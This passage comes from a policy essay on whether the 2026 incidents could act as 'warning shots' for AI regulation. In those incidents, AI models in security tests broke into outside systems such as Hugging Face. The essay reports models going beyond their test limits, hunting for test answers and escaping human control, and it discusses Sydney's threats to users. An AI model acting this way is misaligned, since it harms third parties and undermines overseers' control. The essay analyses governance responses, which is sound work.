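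Companies can ignore the White House agreement without breaking the law, so it is not a safety rule. But if the public blames every AI system for the failure of one, AI companies have a reason to hold each other to the agreement, as nuclear operators hold each other to safety standards through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by 4 December, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep stricter laws of their own. The proposals differ in how much they would demand of companies:

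- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

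The SAFE AI Act fits the summer's incidents best. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in pre-release tests, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent them. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed that the tests were connected to the internet, and liability would have given the company a stronger reason to check. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and companies release new models every few months.

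### The case against new rules

Trump's most frequent objection is that regulation would help China overtake the United States. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% of respondents agreed that staying ahead was important, but Americans seem to care more about control. In the October poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These polls don't show whether slower development would give China the lead.

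Another objection is that the companies asking for rules would benefit from them. In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry takes control of its regulator for its own benefit. The charge is plausible because large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than small ones, and a rule that makes every leading company wait could protect whoever is ahead. But the plan would apply to the leading companies, including Amodei's own. Polio vaccine makers also had commercial reasons to support stricter testing in 1955, and the testing was still needed.

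Constellation Research warns that regulation will have unintended consequences, and raises the possibility of a body like FINRA, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. Anthropic paused its security tests, added monitoring that can stop a model while it is working, and set stricter conditions for outside testers, so an opponent of new laws could argue that the companies found and fixed the problem themselves. But Anthropic missed one incident for seven months, and two of the victims learned of the break-ins only when the company told them. With a government inspector, the public would not have had to rely on the company's decision to investigate, though the inspector would not necessarily have done better.

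### How much did the incidents cause?

The incidents changed what the companies did. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic says that the incidents increased discussion of pacing. But they probably don't explain everything the companies did afterwards. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he said that no incident had prompted the decision.

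The incidents plausibly affected politics too. The breaches put more pressure on Trump's hands-off approach, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. In Kingdon's terms, they drew attention to a problem, while the bills supplied proposals. The politics were only partly favourable, because the president opposed binding rules. The incidents also had fewer sympathetic victims than the fake nude images that helped bring about the EU's ban, since almost nobody could picture the people whose records Claude had read.

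The incidents' effect on public opinion is much harder to determine, because so much else was happening. Company leaders were warning about their own products, and Quinnipiac introduced its September results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The incidents partly caused those warnings, so it may not make sense to treat the warnings as a separate cause. When an incident alarms an AI company's chief executive, the public may hear about it mainly from that executive.

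Factors unrelated to the incidents could also have made people more hostile to AI. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% already had that worry in early June. Electricity prices were rising, and candidates from both parties were campaigning against AI expansion before November's midterm elections. Yet expected harm in daily life did not rise, so the incidents probably had little effect on that measure, unless something else offset it.

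The Annenberg Public Policy Center could still run a much better test by surveying its panel of Americans again. It questioned them about AI in February and March, and again in a survey that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. It kept 93% of the panel between the two rounds. Repeating the same questions would show whose views had changed, but it would not separate the effect of the incidents from that of the election.

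## Could small AI failures build support for governing far more capable AI?

Small AI failures could build support for governing far more capable AI, but probably only if people have already heard of the larger danger and somebody has a proposal ready. In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an event short of catastrophe that makes extreme future risks seem real to the public or to governments. The hope that warning shots will bring strong safety rules depends on three premises:

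- AI will cause smaller failures before it causes a catastrophe.
- People will see those failures as signs of a larger danger.
- Governments will act on the larger danger, and not only on the failure itself.

The argument fails if any of its three steps is false. If each step has a 70% chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Someone could therefore find every step likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

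### Will smaller failures come first?

Smaller AI failures that could have served as warning shots happened even before the security tests that went wrong in summer 2026. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written that August, lists several that led to little action. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several attacks. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.

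Early failures may not closely resemble the catastrophe people fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second. Any disaster that people survive and learn from would therefore probably come from a weaker system. Damage may not grow in proportion to capability either. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

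### Will people see a larger danger?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people learn from an event only if they already have a way to interpret it. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Elmore imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients after calculating that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the rest disagree about what the event means.

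According to Elmore, a warning shot works when people already know what evidence would show that AI is dangerous, quickly recognise the event as that evidence, and see something they can do about it. ChatGPT met these conditions for Elmore, who knew the arguments about whether machines could ever use language like people and left another field to campaign. But Elmore is only one person, and was unusually well prepared. The theory fits Lundgren and Tallberg's survey finding that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it, although people who are already worried may also read more about AI.

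In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about it, not an observation. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened some of its users in 2023, some people took this as a sign of danger and others as a funny bug that Microsoft would soon fix. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always reply that the danger was exaggerated. Branwen calls the idea of a warning shot circular because people are promising to believe in a risk once an event has convinced them of it.

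People also disagreed about what the AI break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes replies on Bluesky that called it a marketing stunt, or said that the models had no intentions and had merely imitated hacker stories. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists better reasons for calm, including that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. But it concludes that these reasons miss the point, because the models were looking for the answers to their test, and people had been warning that AI would pursue goals by means nobody intended.

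We think Branwen is right that interpretation matters, but we disagree if the claim is that events cannot persuade anyone. People had to interpret Chernobyl too, and it still turned many of them against nuclear power, though it did far more harm than any AI failure so far.

Some of Elmore's readers defended a more modest version of the hopeful argument. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that Elmore had criticised a weak form of it, in which a small disaster is enough on its own. Another commenter, Jack_S, preferred to speak of windows of opportunity, which campaigners should prepare for and which may not involve a disaster. Elmore agreed with Jack_S's practical suggestions, so the two mostly differ over how much an unprepared public would learn.

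### Will governments act on the larger danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They also cite COVID-19, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident may have caused the pandemic.

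After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government already wanted one.

The Hugging Face break-in prompted efforts both to use more AI and to regulate it. Platformer reports that the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI tools for cyber-defence, because limits on American models had left Hugging Face relying on Chinese ones. Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would make leading companies build a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order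 them to use it. The bill covers loss of control over an AI, so it addresses the larger danger.

Other proposals suit ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes Senator Josh Hawley's argument for making developers liable: "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability would give companies a reason to prevent break-ins, but it cannot fully deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

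Even Hugging Face, the victim of an attack by an AI model, asked for little new law. In August its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but was ambivalent about a kill switch, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. By mid-September he thought existing cyber laws were probably enough, Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*.

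Governments could also regulate AI too strictly. Vasco Grilo, another of Elmore's readers, puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million and expects people to overreact to AI. Grilo's example is self-driving cars, whose accidents seem to upset people more than deaths caused by human drivers. If Grilo is right about the risk, a warning shot that led to strict rules would do more harm than good.

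### Could engineers learn more than politicians?

A commenter called dsj replied to Elmore that accidents matter mainly because they give engineers detailed examples of real failures. In dsj's view, AI safety will improve as aviation safety has, through investigation of each accident. If so, public alarm matters much less. The argument also counts against pausing AI until researchers have made it safe, because they would have no experience of real use to learn from.

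Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI engineers can learn as much from failures as engineers in other fields. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line and found that the cabin's pure oxygen had made the fire worse. It could do this because its engineers understood every component. AI companies train their models instead of designing them part by part. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that when a model misbehaves, these companies retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

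Anthropic's reruns of its failed tests were much like repeating a flight in a simulator. Such experiments are better at showing when a model misbehaves than why. Knowing when may be enough to fix a test, but it gives little assurance about a much more capable model.

### Eight criteria, applied to the incidents of 2026

A framework published in 2026 by supporters of a halt to frontier AI development lists eight criteria that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. It concludes that such a warning shot may never occur. An AI-made pandemic, for instance, would be shocking, but investigators might never establish AI's role, and people would want to use AI to fight the disease.

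The table below applies the criteria to the security tests of 2026. The grades are our own.

| Criterion | What it requires | The 2026 test incidents | Our grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Four companies acknowledged break-ins | Pass |
| Timely | Governments still have time to respond | Nobody knows how much time is left | Uncertain |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | No known injuries and few identifiable victims | Fail |
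| Sudden | It creates a shared moment | Most disclosures came within weeks | Pass |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | It surprised politicians more than specialists | Uncertain |
| Attribution | People think AI caused it | Companies named their own models | Pass |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Calls for a slowdown, but also for more AI in cyber-defence | Uncertain |
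| Response availability | A suitable policy is ready | Several bills, but no agreement on one | Pass, narrowly |

The five criteria are meant to be requirements, so four passes don't make up for one fail. Others could reasonably grade the incidents differently. On backlash, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the episode was costing OpenAI millions. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to harm them in daily life was about the same in September as in March.

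The requirement for surprise seems to conflict with Elmore's advice to prepare people. An event will not change the minds of people who fully expected it, but they need to have thought about the danger beforehand to understand what the event means. Elmore proposes teaching people a general view of the risk instead of specific scenarios, so that they can recognise a failure nobody predicted.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

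One country's rules may not be enough, because companies elsewhere can build the same technology. A study of crises including Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 identified five conditions that make an international agreement more likely. The ozone hole, discovered in 1985, met these conditions unusually well, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

| Condition | Ozone hole | AI incidents of 2026 (our judgement) |
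|---|---|---|
| A capable institution already exists | The UN's environment programme had set up a framework | Not met: no AI body combines expertise with the authority to convene rivals |
| The cause is clear | Chemists had proposed it in 1974 | Met: company records identify the models |
| Harm crosses borders | The ozone layer protects every country | Barely met: little cross-border harm has come to light |
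| Political interests align | DuPont had profitable substitutes and Washington backed a treaty | Not met: Washington opposes strict rules and fears losing to China |
| A solution is available | Substitutes, and a treaty that countries could tighten | Partly met: national bills, but no agreed treaty text |

Political interests differed even within the United States. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators in both parties were concerned about AI systems escaping human control, but at the September hearing senators disagreed over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

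Severe harm cannot make up for missing conditions. COVID-19 killed millions, and countries still argue about its origin. The pandemic treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. But the study covers only a few famous cases, and its conditions overlap, so meeting three of the five does not mean a 60% chance of a treaty.

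### How early failures could reduce later support

People may become used to AI failures, especially if nobody seems to get hurt. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than those who did not. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

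In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied how near misses affect choices about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Either description fits the 2026 tests, so AI companies and their critics can each choose the one that suits them.

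People can reasonably take some reassurance from harmless break-ins by AI models. Suppose they think such break-ins cause disaster either half the time or a tenth of the time, and consider the two rates equally likely. After one harmless break-in, the probability they should give the higher rate falls from 50% to 36%, and after five in a row it falls to 5%. This reasoning is sound if the models stay the same, but if each one is much more capable than the last, harmless break-ins by old models are poor evidence about new ones.

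Companies can also get used to failure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers repeatedly found damaged seals on Space Shuttle flights, and how each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The paper argues that AI companies are drifting in the same direction. An anonymous OpenAI employee quoted in *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". However, the paper chose cases that had ended in disaster, so its evidence cannot show how often such drift leads to one.

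There is less evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and the storm hit North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. People may be less forgiving of false AI alarms, because everyone could see that Bertha was real. If an AI catastrophe does not happen, people cannot easily tell whether the warning was wrong, premature or successful. Jack_S therefore advises campaigners to protect their credibility by saving some of their more alarming language for when it will seem appropriate.

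We worry more about rules aimed at the wrong danger than about false alarms. A law that required companies to disconnect security tests from the internet would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, but it would do nothing about a model that behaves well in every test and pursues other aims after release. Politicians could still claim to have dealt with rogue AI, and it would be harder to get their attention for a broader law.

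A narrow law can help with later dangers if it creates powers that officials can reuse. The American licensing law of 1902, for example, later helped officials respond to the Cutter incident. A law that gave inspectors access to AI companies' records would probably be more useful against later dangers than a ban on one bad testing practice.

### What can people prepare beforehand?

Regulators can only learn from incidents they hear about, so they first need to define what counts as one. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, while another register, AIAAIC, defines an incident as something that becomes public. Only the first, broader definition covers a break-in that a company discovers and keeps quiet about, which is the kind of case a regulator would otherwise miss. *The safety failures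 we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI make near misses easy to report and protect the people who raise concerns.

Standard reports would also make public attention depend less on how companies present their failures. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incidents drew a response partly because the companies stressed that they mattered. Few people noticed earlier escapes by one of Anthropic's models, which the company had described deep in a 244-page document.

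Independent investigation could prevent much of the confusion in Elmore's hospital example if investigators worked quickly. Barkett and colleagues want a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, funded from outside the industry and with access that does not depend on a company's cooperation. Two outside firms published reports on the Hugging Face break-in alongside OpenAI's own, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

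Campaigners and legislators can draft laws in advance, as Jack_S suggests. Romano's criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley applies here, because a bill drafted in advance may still be bad. The best time for opponents to look for the bill's flaws is the calm period before an incident.

Governments and companies could also agree beforehand on what would make them act. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes asking politicians or military leaders in advance which demonstration would persuade them. This partly answers Branwen, since people would have to commit before they knew the result. But such commitments are hard to enforce if the company that makes one also judges whether it applies. OpenAI had promised that if a model could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, it would halt development until it had specified adequate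 safeguards. Safety experts thought that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had reached that level. OpenAI did not reply when Platformer asked whether it agreed. In August it said that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

### Is it wrong to hope for a warning shot?

Elmore refuses to hope for a disaster, calling such hopes callous and saying they distract campaigners from preventing the harm. A possible reply is that if a small failure would prevent human extinction, it seems right to prefer a world in which it happens. But that preference does not justify causing the failure or letting it happen, because the victims would suffer a certain harm for an uncertain benefit without being asked.

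A researcher who thinks a public accident would help their cause also has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw they could report. If the public found out, people might trust safety researchers as little as they trusted officials after BSE. Staged demonstrations and published near misses can provide some of the same evidence without hurting anyone, though the near-miss research suggests they may alarm fewer people.
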